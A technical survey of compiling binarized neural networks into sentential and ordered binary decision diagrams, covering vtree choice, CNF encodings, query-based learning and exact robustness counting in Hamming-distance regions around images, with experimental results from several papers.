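Van den Broeck and Darwiche proved that a single conjunction can take exponential time with merging. They construct a function that has a small reduced SDD, but conjoining it with a single variable W makes the reduced SDD exponentially large under the same vtree. Before the conjunction, n branches have different subs (W ∨ Z₁, W ∨ Z₂ and so on). Conjoining with W reduces each of these subs to W, so Apply must merge the n primes into one, and the merged prime has no small reduced SDD under that vtree.

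Skipping the merging is much worse in practice. Van den Broeck and Darwiche compiled 30 benchmark circuits both ways, using a fixed vtree. Without merging, ten of them failed to compile, often because the 4 GB of memory ran out. One of the others had an SDD of size 890 with merging and about 9.2 million without it. Merging helps because each function has only one reduced SDD for a given vtree. Apply stores its results, so it can reuse them when the same two functions come up again. Without merging, the same function appears in different forms, and Apply has to repeat the work for each one.

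Combining the neurons takes relatively few operations, but the resulting diagrams can become very large. An output neuron that takes inputs from 200 hidden neurons has a grid of at most 100 × 101 = 10,100 nodes, and each node takes two conjunctions and one disjunction, for a total of about 30,000 operations. But the result of one operation is an input to the next, so the size bounds multiply. For m SDDs of size n, repeated use of the product rule guarantees only that the result has size O(nᵐ), which is 10⁴⁰ for 20 SDDs of size 100. Sizes can in fact grow almost this fast, because a diagram for several neurons may have to keep track of all their partial sums at once. The running example avoids this growth because h₁ and h₂ have the same weights, so a single count serves both.

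The intermediate SDDs can also be far larger than the final one. De Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation*, proved that this is unavoidable for some CNF formulas. Each of their formulas has one variable per edge of a graph and specifies, for each vertex, whether the number of true edges must be odd or even. For a triangle with edges x, y and z, the conditions could be that x differs from z, x equals y, and y equals z. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three.

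On suitable larger graphs, the complete formula is also contradictory, so its final diagram is the constant 0. But conjoining the clauses step by step produces satisfiable parts of the formula along the way, and these require exponentially large diagrams. De Colnet and Mengel's result holds for every order of conjoining the clauses, even if the compiler changes the vtree as it goes. It also holds for satisfiable formulas. Adding a new variable x to every clause makes the whole formula equivalent to x, whose diagram has constant size, but the intermediate diagrams are still large.

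Since a CNF formula can be written as a step-activation network, some networks have this problem too. The proof does not apply directly to fully connected BNNs, because their hidden neurons read every input and so cannot represent short clauses. De Colnet and Mengel point out that top-down compilers, which record the steps of an exhaustive search for satisfying inputs, do not build such intermediate diagrams. These compilers need a complete formula to search, usually in CNF.

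### Choosing a vtree

Each neuron in the wired circuit can have its own variable order, but the SDDs need a common vtree, and a vtree that is good for one neuron may be bad for another. The variable order does not affect the size of a single BNN neuron's OBDD, so the choice matters only when we combine neurons.

There are many more vtrees to choose from than variable orders. *Dynamic Minimization of Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Choi and Darwiche, 2013) counts 120 vtrees and 24 orders for four variables, and 30,240 vtrees and 720 orders for six. The larger choice can allow a much smaller diagram, since *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proved that an SDD can be exponentially smaller than an OBDD.

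Choi and Darwiche search for a good vtree during compilation by making small changes to the current one. A rotation regroups the variables without changing their left-to-right order, and a swap exchanges the two subtrees below a node. Together, these two operations can reach every vtree. At each node, the algorithm tries 24 local arrangements and keeps the one with the smallest SDD. If a pass over the vtree changes the SDD's size by more than 1%, the algorithm makes another. The SDDs they found were about ten times smaller than the OBDDs that the widely used package CUDD found by reordering variables.

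Vtree search takes time, but it can also save time by keeping intermediate diagrams small. On one of Van den Broeck and Darwiche's benchmarks, using vtree search instead of a fixed vtree cut compilation time from 263 seconds to 0.66 seconds and the SDD's size from 668,531 to 3,056. On most of their easier benchmarks, the search made compilation slower. OBDDs have a similar trade-off. In the experiments in *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026), CUDD's size-oriented reordering gave smaller diagrams but often took much longer.

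### A network for handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues tested the bottom-up method on the 256-pixel USPS digits. Their network had two small convolution layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and one output neuron. They trained it with sigmoid activations, which change smoothly from 0 to 1 and so allow gradient descent, then replaced the sigmoids with step functions. They report very high accuracies for networks trained on these digits. They also found that compact SDDs are feasible even though there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, and the small patches probably help.

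The SDD exactly represents the network with step functions, which differs slightly from the network that gradient descent trained. In *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) replaced the sigmoids with step functions in a network of nearly the same design, and its accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%. The first layer of their network reads 3 × 3 patches that start two pixels apart, so neighboring patches share a row or column of pixels. This means that the neurons being combined can share variables even in a convolutional network.

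Tang and colleagues wanted to make the wired circuit smaller. They compile each neuron into an "aligned" diagram, in which all nodes at the same depth test the same variable but a variable may appear at several depths. The algorithm adds one level at a time, choosing the variable that best separates the inputs the neuron accepts from those it rejects, and merges nodes with similar shares of accepted inputs. It has to go through all 2ⁿ inputs of a neuron, which is easy for a 3 × 3 patch with its 512 inputs but impossible for a neuron that reads a whole image. They compared the wired circuits for ten networks:

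| How the neurons were compiled | Gates in the wired circuit |
|---|---|
| Aligned diagrams | 1,595 to 4,963 |
| Exact OBDDs, best of 100 random orders | 3,994 to 6,049 |
| OBDDs after rounding the weights to 2–4 digits | 37,474 to 57,511 |

On average, the aligned diagrams needed about 37% fewer gates than the exact OBDDs. The high gate counts for rounded weights are surprising, because rounding is supposed to make neurons easier to compile. Most of these gates are probably duplicates, because the table of partial sums has a separate node for each sum, even where two sums leave the same function of the remaining inputs. With four digits, a rounded neuron computes almost the same function as the original, so its reduced OBDD should be about the same size.

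Under a fixed vtree, exact circuits for the same function compile to the same reduced SDD. A smaller circuit therefore cannot give a smaller SDD in this case, although Tang and colleagues expect it to. It can still save time and memory during compilation, and it may change the result of a vtree search.

Training can also keep neuron diagrams small. In *On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations*, Kennedy, Kindo and Choi (2023) cap the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's integer weights and threshold at a budget B, which limits its OBDD to O(nB) nodes. They prove that finding the weights with the smallest squared error within the budget is NP-hard. If they instead fit the weights to the joint distribution of features and labels, as naive Bayes does, they can find the best weights for a given budget in O(nB²) time. The method needs a label for the neuron's output in each training example,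 which hidden neurons lack, so it does not directly extend to whole networks.

### The route through a CNF formula

*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) compiles a BNN by first writing it as a CNF formula over the input features. For each neuron, the method fills in an array. The entry in row k and column t is a formula for "at least t of the first k literals are true". This condition holds if at least t of the first k − 1 literals are true, or if the k-th literal is true and so are at least t − 1 of the earlier ones. The last entry represents the neuron and becomes an input to the next layer's arrays.

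These are much the same partial counts as in Zhang and colleagues' grid, but each entry holds a complete formula instead of a node with two edges, so the formulas repeat parts that a diagram would share. Bertossi and León give the example of a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron's formula contains five literals, so substituting the hidden neurons' formulas into the output neuron's gives 25. Another layer of the same kind would give 125. To limit this growth, they convert each entry to CNF immediately and simplify it with a SAT solver. This reduces the 25 literals to three clauses, which together mean that no two inputs are both 1.

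In the running example, h₁ fires if every set of three inputs contains a 1, which takes four clauses to express. "Not h₂" holds if every set of three inputs contains a 0, which takes another four. The network can therefore be written as a CNF formula with eight clauses of three literals each. In general, "at least k of n literals are true" needs one clause for every set of n − k + 1 literals. A neuron with 13 inputs and a threshold of 7 needs 1,716 clauses, compared with 49 nodes in the grid. A neuron that reads 784 pixels and has a threshold of 392 needs more than 10²³⁴ clauses.

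Auxiliary variables, like those in Narodytska and colleagues' encoding, would keep the formula short. Bertossi and León avoid them because they want to compute Shapley scores, which measure how much each feature contributes to a decision. Their algorithm needs a deterministic circuit over the input features alone, and eliminating auxiliary variables after compilation can destroy determinism.

They tested their method on a BNN that predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above average. The network has 13 binary inputs, one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron. The CNF formula had 2,391 clauses and took 1.3 hours to produce. PySDD, a software package for SDDs, then chose a vtree and compiled the formula, and a short program converted the SDD into a smooth d-DNNF with at most two inputs per gate. These last steps took 0.83 seconds in total. The final circuit had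 18,671 nodes.

Nearly all the time therefore went into the formula, even though the network has only 2¹³ = 8,192 possible inputs. It would have been much easier to evaluate the network on each input and merge identical parts of the resulting decision tree. The final circuit is also larger than necessary. Any Boolean function of 13 variables has an ordered diagram with at most 1,299 nodes in which every path tests every variable, and this diagram can be written as a smooth circuit with fewer than 4,000 gates. The experiment shows that the CNF route works from start to finish with existing software, but not that it can handle networks with too many possible inputs to enumerate.

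On the bottom-up route, the wired circuit stays small, but the SDDs may become very large. On the CNF route, the formula itself can become very large before compilation starts. The intermediate SDDs can too, because PySDD compiles the formula by conjoining clauses. The networks in the two experiments are too different to compare sizes or times directly, but for neurons with many inputs, starting from a grid is clearly better than starting from a list of clauses.

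An advantage of a complete CNF formula is that a compiler can study its structure before choosing a vtree. In *SDD* (2011), Darwiche proved that a CNF formula with n variables and treewidth w has an SDD of size O(n·2ʷ). Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and here the graph links any two variables that appear in the same clause. But Bertossi and León's formula has a treewidth of 12, the highest possible for 13 variables, because every hidden neuron reads every input. The bound is then on the order of 13 × 2¹² = 53,248, more than six times the number of possible inputs. The graph also links every variable to every other, so a compiler can't use it to decide which variables to group. In a convolutional network, a compiler can base the vtree on the patches, keeping pixels from the same patch close together.

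## How can compilation be confined to the inputs near one example?

Many questions about a classifier concern only the inputs close to a given one. For example, whether flipping up to five pixels can change an image's label depends only on how the network labels the images within Hamming distance 5. A diagram that is correct on those images is enough to answer the question, and it may be easy to build even if the diagram for all inputs is not. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried building both in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (2023), for a BNN with 64 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and ten classes. Compiling the network for the inputs within distance 5 of an image took about one second on average, while compiling it for all inputs did not finish within their eight-hour limit, even with 39 parallel workers.

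### Why a small region helps

Flipping one input of a BNN neuron changes its number of true literals by one, so flipping at most r inputs changes that number by at most r. Suppose a first-layer neuron has threshold k, and t of its literals are true on the example at the center of the region. The neuron outputs 1 throughout the region if t is at least k + r, and 0 if t is less than k − r. The diagram only has to represent the remaining neurons, whose counts are close to their thresholds.

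Later layers become simpler too, because few combinations of hidden values can occur. There are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 images within distance 2 of a 100-pixel image, so a hidden layer of 100 neurons can produce at most 5,051 of its 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable outputs.

In the running example, the region of radius 1 around the input 0000 contains five inputs. None has more than one 1, so neither hidden neuron fires and the network outputs 0 on the whole region. In the region of radius 1 around 1100, the network accepts 1100 and rejects its four neighbors, which have one or three 1s. The formula x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ matches the network on this region. Its OBDD has four decision nodes, half as many as the OBDD of the whole network.

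The diagram's value outside the region is a matter of convention. Shih allows any value there, so a network that gives the whole region one label can compile to a single leaf. Zhang and colleagues build one diagram per class, which is 1 on the inputs in the region that belong to that class and 0 everywhere else. This makes counting easier, but the diagram must also encode the region's boundary. If a network gives every possible input the same label, the region's diagram for that label is therefore larger than the diagram for all inputs, which is a single leaf.

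### The region as a cardinality constraint

An input lies within distance r of an example exactly when it agrees with the example on at least n − r of the n features. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the region of radius 2 around (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) contains the inputs for which at least three of the literals x₁, x₂, x₃, ¬x₄ and ¬x₅ are true. This condition is a cardinality constraint, like a BNN neuron's, so the same grid represents it, with (n − r)(r + 1) nodes. The region of radius 5 around a 784-pixel image contains about 2.5 trillion images, but its diagram has only 779 × 6 = 4,674 nodes.

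Zhang and colleagues also use regions in which a chosen set of features varies freely while the others keep their values, for example to study changes to the top row of an image. The diagram of such a region is a chain with one node for each fixed feature.

### Learning the diagram from queries

The method Shih describes derives from Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. An OBDD that tests every variable on every path is a finite automaton with the OBDD's nodes as its states. Atsuyoshi Nakamura adapted Angluin's algorithm to OBDDs in 2005.

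The algorithm learns an unknown function through two kinds of queries. A membership query returns the function's value on a chosen input. An equivalence query checks whether a candidate diagram computes the function and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, an input on which the two differ.

Running the BNN answers a membership query. Shih answers equivalence queries with a SAT solver. The encoding of Narodytska and colleagues turns the network into a CNF formula with a variable O for the network's output. A standard translation turns the candidate diagram into another CNF formula, with five clauses per node and a variable R for the diagram's output. Shih joins the two formulas, adds a third that describes the region, and requires O and R to differ. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, its input bits are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the diagram matches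 the network on the entire region, and the algorithm stops.

A counterexample shows that some node of the candidate diagram merges partial inputs that need separate nodes. Two partial inputs may lead to the same node only if the network gives them the same output under every completion. Suppose that, for the running example, a candidate diagram sends both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 to one node, which accepts if exactly two of the other three inputs are 1. This is correct for x₁ = 0. But the diagram rejects 1100, which the network accepts, so 1100 is a counterexample. The network rejects 0100, so the completion 100 distinguishes x₁ = 1 from x₁ = 0. The algorithm splits the node into B0 and B1, the nodes of the correct diagram.

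The algorithm finds the node to split by following the counterexample through the candidate diagram until membership queries show that a step is wrong. It assigns partial inputs to nodes using a binary tree of the completions that distinguish the nodes.

If the final diagram has n nodes and m variables, Nakamura's version needs n equivalence queries and 6n² + n log m membership queries. For a diagram with 2,202 nodes and 64 variables, this means 2,202 calls to the SAT solver and about 29 million evaluations of the network.

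Shih points out that we can stop early and extend the result later. After learning the diagram for a small region, we can use it as the first candidate for a larger one. If we keep enlarging the region until it includes every input, we get a diagram of the complete decision function. Until then, the diagram may be wrong for inputs outside the region.

### Experiments with learned diagrams

Shih tested the method on two networks that tell handwritten zeros from eights in black-and-white USPS images. One was a BNN with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons, 2 outputs and 94% accuracy. The other was a convolutional step-activation network with 256 inputs and 97% accuracy. Even the small BNN needed a CNF formula with 41,553 clauses, which a preprocessing program reduced to 23,254.

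For each network, Shih compiled regions around a zero, an eight and a picture of a smile, with a limit of one hour per region. The BNN classifies the smile as an eight and the convolutional network classifies it as a zero. The table gives the largest radius reported for each image:

| Network | Image | Radius | Images in the region | Nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN | zero | 7 | 704 million | 2,202 | 2,166 |
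| BNN | eight | 7 | 704 million | 2,431 | 3,168 |
| BNN | smile | 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 3,336 |
| Convolutional | zero | 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 | 450 |
| Convolutional | eight | 6 | 378 billion | 3,345 | 3,486 |
| Convolutional | smile | 5 | 9 billion | 3,269 | 1,661 |

The diagram is a single leaf as long as the BNN gives every image in the region the same label. Around the image of a zero, this holds up to radius 5, where the diagram took two seconds to learn. At radius 6, the diagram had 509 nodes and took 403 seconds.

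Around the smile, the BNN's diagram already had 258 nodes at radius 2. Shih suggests that a network's behavior has less structure around an image unlike any it was trained on. The smile is also closer to the boundary between the two classes, since flipping a few pixels can change its label, and this alone would make its diagrams grow at a smaller radius.

The SAT queries took most of the time. As the diagrams grew, the membership queries also became a bottleneck, because their number grows with the square of the diagram's size. The fully connected BNN was harder to compile than a convolutional network, so Shih reduced its images to 8 × 8 pixels. At that size, the method could compile a convolutional network for all 2⁶⁴ inputs.

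The finished diagrams also gave exact counts of misclassified images. Within distance 6 of the zero, the 256-input network misclassifies 20,413,779 of the 378 billion images, or about 0.005%. Within the same distance of the eight, it misclassifies 181,664,350, or about 0.05%. Sampling can easily miss errors this rare. A random sample of a thousand images from the region around the zero would contain no misclassified image about 95% of the time.

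### Building the diagram block by block

BDD4BNN, the tool that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2021, builds the diagram directly from the network's cardinality constraints. There is one for each hidden neuron and, for s classes, another s(s − 1) that compare the classes in pairs. The algorithm keeps track of the values that can reach each block, starting with the diagram of the input region, and goes through the blocks in order:

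1. For each neuron in the block, it builds the grid for the neuron's constraint. It then introduces a new variable for the neuron's output and requires this variable to be true exactly when the constraint holds.
2. It conjoins these diagrams with the diagram of the values that can reach the block. The result links every reachable input of the block to the output it produces.
3. It eliminates the block's input variables, which leaves the set of outputs the block can produce. Only these values can reach the next block.
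4. From the second block on, it conjoins the new diagram with the one for the earlier blocks and eliminates the variables between them. The result links the network's inputs directly to the outputs of the latest block.

At the output block, the algorithm conjoins the reachable values with the s − 1 constraints for each class, then links each result to the network's inputs as in step 4. This gives one diagram per class, over the input features alone, and together the diagrams divide the region among the classes. Separate diagrams are convenient when only one class matters, for example when counting the images near a given one that the network labels as a 4.

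Eliminating a variable keeps every assignment to the other variables that makes the OBDD true for at least one value of the eliminated variable. Eliminating the variables for hidden neurons does not change the classification, because each input fixes their values. The result is still an OBDD, so counting remains easy. In the worst case, elimination takes time exponential in the number of variables, but Zhang and colleagues report that it worked well in their experiments.

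In the running example, we can treat the outputs 1 and 0 as two classes and compile the region of radius 1 around 1100. After step 2, the diagram for the hidden layer represents these five cases:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1000 and 0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 and 1101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Step 3 leaves the three pairs (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The output neuron accepts only (1, 0). Linking this pair back to the inputs gives a diagram for class 1 that is true only on 1100. The diagram for class 0 is true on the other four inputs.

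The order of the conjunctions in step 2 affects the running time. A simple method adds neurons one at a time to a growing diagram. BDD4BNN instead splits the neurons in half, builds a diagram for each half in the same way, and conjoins the two. The number of conjunctions is about the same, but the intermediate diagrams are smaller. In the 2023 experiments, this made compilation 2.3 to 4 times faster on two networks with 100 inputs.

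Restricting each block to its reachable values matters far more. Zhang and colleagues switched this restriction off for the same two networks, one with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons and the other with hidden layers of 100 and 50. Even at radius 2, every run exceeded eight hours or 256 GB of memory. With the restriction, the two networks took 0.42 and 1.74 seconds on a single worker.

When the region is the whole input space, the effect of restricting compilation to reachable hidden-layer outputs depends on the shape of the network. A network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons in its first hidden layer can produce at most 2¹⁶ of that layer's 2⁶⁴ conceivable outputs. It compiled in seconds with the restriction but timed out without it, even with 39 workers. In two networks whose hidden layers were no wider than the input, nearly all outputs were reachable, so computing the reachable set only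 added time.

### Running it in parallel

Zhang and colleagues tried three levels of parallel computation in the 2023 version of their tool, renamed BNNQuanalyst. The lowest level uses Sylvan, a software package that divides individual diagram operations among several workers. The middle level also builds the two halves of a hidden block in parallel, and does the same with the diagrams of the different classes. Combining these two levels worked best.

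The highest level builds all the blocks at once, so the program cannot use the values that can reach a block, which are known only after the previous block is finished. Building them together did not improve performance even on the whole input space, where Zhang and colleagues had expected it to help most.

For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, compiling a region of radius 4 took an average of 1,747 seconds with the sequential package CUDD. The parallel package Sylvan took 671 seconds with one worker and 45 seconds with 39 workers. On easy tasks, coordinating the workers can take longer than the compilation itself. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, compiling a region of radius 2 took 23 seconds with one worker but 70 seconds with 39.

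Adding workers only slightly expanded the range of problems the method could finish. At radius 5, Zhang and colleagues ran 120 tasks, with ten images for each of twelve networks. CUDD finished 69 of them, and Sylvan with 39 workers finished 95.

### How the two methods compare

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues set their running times against the 403 seconds that learning had taken for the BNN with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs at radius 6. At the same radius, BDD4BNN took about 3 seconds for a larger network with 64 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. This comparison is rough because the networks and the computers were different. For the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran both methods on the smaller network and the three images from the earlier experiments:

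| Region | Learning from queries | Building from constraints (CUDD) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, radius 6 | 437 seconds | less than 0.01 seconds |
| Zero, radius 7 | 2,210 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Eight, radius 7 | 3,231 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Smile, radius 5 | 25,645 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Smile, radius 6 | more than 8 hours | 0.25 seconds |

The diagrams were of similar size, so the difference comes from how the two methods build them. Learning needs a SAT call for every node, while building from constraints only has to combine the grids of five hidden neurons, whose outputs can take at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The gap might be smaller for networks with many hidden neurons, where building from constraints also takes minutes or hours.

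Learning is still more general than BDD4BNN, which requires every neuron to be a cardinality constraint. Learning needs only a way to run the classifier and a CNF formula for it, so Shih could also apply the method to a convolutional network with real-valued weights. But there is little reason to choose learning for an ordinary fully connected BNN.

### Searching for the largest safe radius

We often want to know how much an image can change before the network becomes unreliable. Zhang and colleagues call a radius safe if the share of inputs within it that are adversarial is at most a chosen threshold, such as 0% or 3%. Their search for the largest safe radius reuses the diagrams from one step to the next.

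The search starts by compiling the network for the inputs within an initial radius, which was 3 in the experiments. If the share is too high, the program reduces the radius by one and conjoins each class diagram with the diagram of the smaller region, so it doesn't have to compile the network again. If the share is low enough, the program increases the radius by one and compiles the network only for inputs at exactly the new radius r. Two cardinality constraints define these inputs, "at least r features differ" and "at most r features differ." The program then adds them to the existing class diagrams with an OR, which works because each diagram is 0 outside its region.

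In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran 80 searches, one for each combination of four networks, ten images and two thresholds (0% and 3%). The program completed 74. The other six, all with the 3% threshold, ran out of time or memory, but each had already found a safe radius.

Of the 74 completed searches, 28 were easy because the network misclassified the original image. The 2021 paper defines an input as adversarial if the network's label for it differs from the true class of the original image, so when the original is misclassified, no radius is safe at a threshold below 100%.

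The most accurate of the four networks had 784 inputs. Its reported radius was exactly 6 for eight of the ten images, at both thresholds. If 6 were the true maximum, the share of adversarial inputs would have to jump from zero at radius 6 to more than 3% at radius 7 for all eight images. More likely, the search stopped at 6 and the real safe radii are larger.

In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues compare each label with the network's own prediction for the original image, so every image has a safe radius of at least 0. They used 39 workers and partly different networks and images, and completed 73 of 80 searches. With a threshold of 0%, the three networks with 100 inputs had a safe radius of 0 in 18 of 30 cases, so flipping a single pixel could change the label. For a network with 784 inputs, the safe radii ranged from 1 to 6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this network is more robust,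 in line with its higher accuracy. But the radii are not directly comparable, because one pixel is a much smaller part of a 784-pixel image than of a 100-pixel one.

### Why the adversarial share can fall

A larger region contains at least as many adversarial inputs as a smaller one, but it also contains more inputs overall. If the added inputs are adversarial less often than those already in the region, the share falls. This happens in the running example around 1100:

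| Radius | Inputs in the region | Adversarial inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 63% |

Flipping any bit of 1100 changes the number of 1s, so all four of its neighbors are adversarial. Of the six inputs at distance 2, four have one 1 turned off and one 0 turned on, so they still have exactly two 1s and the network accepts them.

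Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The share averaged 35.8% at radius 2, 39.0% at radius 3 and 36.7% at radius 4 over ten images. Misclassified images contribute to this pattern under the 2021 definition because their share is 100% at radius 0 and can only stay there or fall.

With a threshold of 0%, every radius below a safe one is also safe, but higher thresholds don't guarantee this. In the running example, with a threshold of 60% and a starting radius of 2, the search accepts radius 2, rejects radius 3 and returns 2 as the largest safe radius, even though radius 1 is unsafe with a share of 80%. To rule this out, we can also check the smaller radii, which only requires conjoining the finished class diagrams with smaller regions and counting again.

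## How large do the compiled diagrams get, and why?

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried to compile five fully connected BNNs for all possible inputs. The largest they finished has 36 inputs, hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, and ten classes. Compiling it took about three hours and produced 152.8 million nodes, although the network classifies only 27% of the test digits correctly. They could not compile a network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons within eight hours.

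| Inputs | Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Seconds | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | about 0 | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 0.78 | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25% | 28 | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27% | 10,925 | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | more than 28,800 | – |

These node counts cover the whole diagram manager, the shared table in which the software stores every diagram, so they could include nodes left over from construction. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues counted only the final class diagrams. For the 36-input network they found 153.4 million nodes, slightly more than the earlier 152.8 million, presumably because a node shared by two classes was counted twice. The final diagrams could therefore have fewer than 153.4 million distinct nodes, and it is not possible to tell from the two counts how many of the original 152.8 million were leftovers.

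The 2023 paper adds a network with 25 inputs and hidden layers of 25, 25 and 20 neurons. Its compiled diagram has 5.1 million nodes, and the network's accuracy is 34%, the highest of any network in the two papers that compiled for all inputs. Running 39 workers in parallel cut the compilation time for the 36-input network to 111 seconds.

The four 16-input networks in the two papers have diagrams of between 16,834 and 19,535 nodes, even though one network has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons and another has layers of 64, 32 and 20. With so few inputs, the size depends mostly on the number of inputs. The running times differ much more, from 0.78 to 31 seconds, probably because the intermediate diagrams have a variable for every hidden neuron. Going from 16 to 25 inputs multiplies the number of nodes by about 280, close to a doubling with each additional input. Going from 25 to 36 inputs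 multiplies it by only 30, perhaps because the 36-input network has a narrower first hidden layer.

### Sizes in small regions

For inputs close to a given image, much larger networks are feasible. Zhang and colleagues compiled eight networks around ten images each. All cases succeeded up to radius 4, as did 75 of 80 at radius 5 and 48 of 80 at radius 6. The table shows averages over the finished cases, with nodes again counted in the whole manager:

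| Inputs | Hidden layers | Nodes, radius 2 | Nodes, radius 4 | Seconds, radius 4 | Nodes, radius 6 | Seconds, radius 6 | Finished at radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 1,559 | 36,796 | 0.11 | 592,104 | 2.9 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 4,670 | 1,018,571 | 109 | 41,883,970 | 17,811 | 5 of 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,295 | 1,575,722 | 653 | – | – | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 6,147 | 1,668,027 | 45 | 172,369,297 | 12,491 | 9 of 10 |
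| 100 | 100, 50 | 6,139 | 2,005,666 | 1,429 | – | – | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 4,630 | 1,603,920 | 101 | 173,316,483 | 20,484 | 5 of 10 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 3,128 | 86,413 | 6.6 | 2,881,468 | 238 | 10 of 10 |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 5,693 | 493,820 | 17 | 16,241,733 | 11,058 | 9 of 10 |

The authors conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably affects performance most, while the number of layers has no consistent effect. The three networks with 100 inputs and a first hidden layer of 50 neurons took between 45 and 109 seconds at radius 4, and the one with a single hidden layer was the slowest. The two networks with a first layer of 100 neurons took 653 and 1,429 seconds.

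In the 2023 experiments at radius 4, the sequential software finished only four of ten images for a 784-input network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, taking 11,203 seconds on average. It finished all ten for a 784-input network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons, taking 74 seconds on average, although that network has twice as many hidden neurons in total.

Running time depends on more than architecture. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. At radius 4, the clothing network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons took 10,283 seconds, compared with 1,747 for the digit network of the same shape. Depth also affected running time when the region consisted of all settings of a few chosen pixels. With 25 free pixels, adding a second hidden layer of 50 neurons to a digit network with a first layer of 100 raised the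 average time from 7,916 to 18,143 seconds, and one of the ten images timed out.

Width affects the running time much more than the size of the result. The 2023 paper reports the average size of the final diagram for the class that the network assigns to the original image. For three networks with 100 inputs, the sizes are:

| | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the region | 5,051 | 166,751 | 4,087,976 |
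| Nodes, one hidden layer of 100 | 2,115 | 42,545 | 625,142 |
| Nodes, hidden layers of 50 and 20 | 2,022 | 40,139 | 679,148 |
| Nodes, hidden layers of 100 and 50 | 2,345 | 55,208 | 870,294 |

At radius 4, the network with a first layer of 50 neurons has a slightly larger diagram than the one with a single layer of 100, but it compiled about ten times faster with the sequential software. All three diagrams grow quickly with the radius, and at radius 4 they have only five to seven images per node.

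When a diagram covers only the inputs within r flips of a given input, its size has an upper limit that holds for any function, not just for BNNs. After reading i variables, the diagram needs separate nodes only for partial inputs with at most r flips so far, since all the others lead to leaf 0. There are C(i, 0) + C(i, 1) + … + C(i, r) of these, where C(i, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the i variables. With r = 4, this allows at most 251,176 nodes after 50 variables, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible settings of those variables. For a fixed radius r, the limit is polynomial in the number of input variables, but increasing the radius by one also raises the polynomial's degree by one.

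For the 784-input network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons, the paper reports much smaller final diagrams, averaging 5,793 nodes at radius 2, 3,125 at radius 3 and 3,901 at radius 4. Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that diagrams grow only moderately in small regions, even for large networks. But the averages include only the images that a competing tool could also handle within eight hours, which were 16 of 30 at radius 2, seven at radius 3 and three at radius 4.

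At radius 3 and 4, the diagrams are exactly the size of the region's own grid, which has 781 × 4 = 3,124 and 780 × 5 = 3,900 nodes, plus one leaf. The network gives every image in these regions the same label, so the diagrams only describe the regions' boundaries. The averages therefore show that diagrams are small in easy cases, but not how large they are for images whose label can change.

### An upper bound from the first hidden layer

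The number of nodes an OBDD needs on a level depends on how much information it must keep about the variables already read. In *A canonical generalization of OBDD*, Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) recall that the width of the smallest OBDD for a given variable order equals the largest number of different functions that can remain after some number of variables have been read.

In a fully connected BNN, the input affects the output only through the first hidden layer. Suppose this layer has w neurons. After i variables, each neuron has between 0 and i true literals. If two partial inputs give all w neurons the same counts, every completion produces the same hidden outputs for both, so the same function remains. There are at most (i + 1)ʷ combinations of counts and 2ⁱ partial inputs, so the OBDD needs at most

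min(2ⁱ, (i + 1)ʷ)

nodes after i variables. With n inputs, this adds up to at most nʷ⁺¹ nodes, which is polynomial in n if w is fixed. The bound holds for every variable order, and the later layers do not enter into it at all.

The bound is most useful for very narrow networks. A network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, like the one in Shih's experiments, has 2³² partial inputs (about 4.3 billion) halfway through the inputs, but at most 33⁵ combinations of counts (about 39 million). With ten hidden neurons, there could be 33¹⁰ combinations (about 1.5 × 10¹⁵) at that point, so the counts no longer guarantee any merging, and (i + 1)ʷ becomes the smaller of the two limits only after 60 variables. For a network with 784 inputs and a first layer of 100 neurons, (i + 1)ʷ is never the smaller limit.

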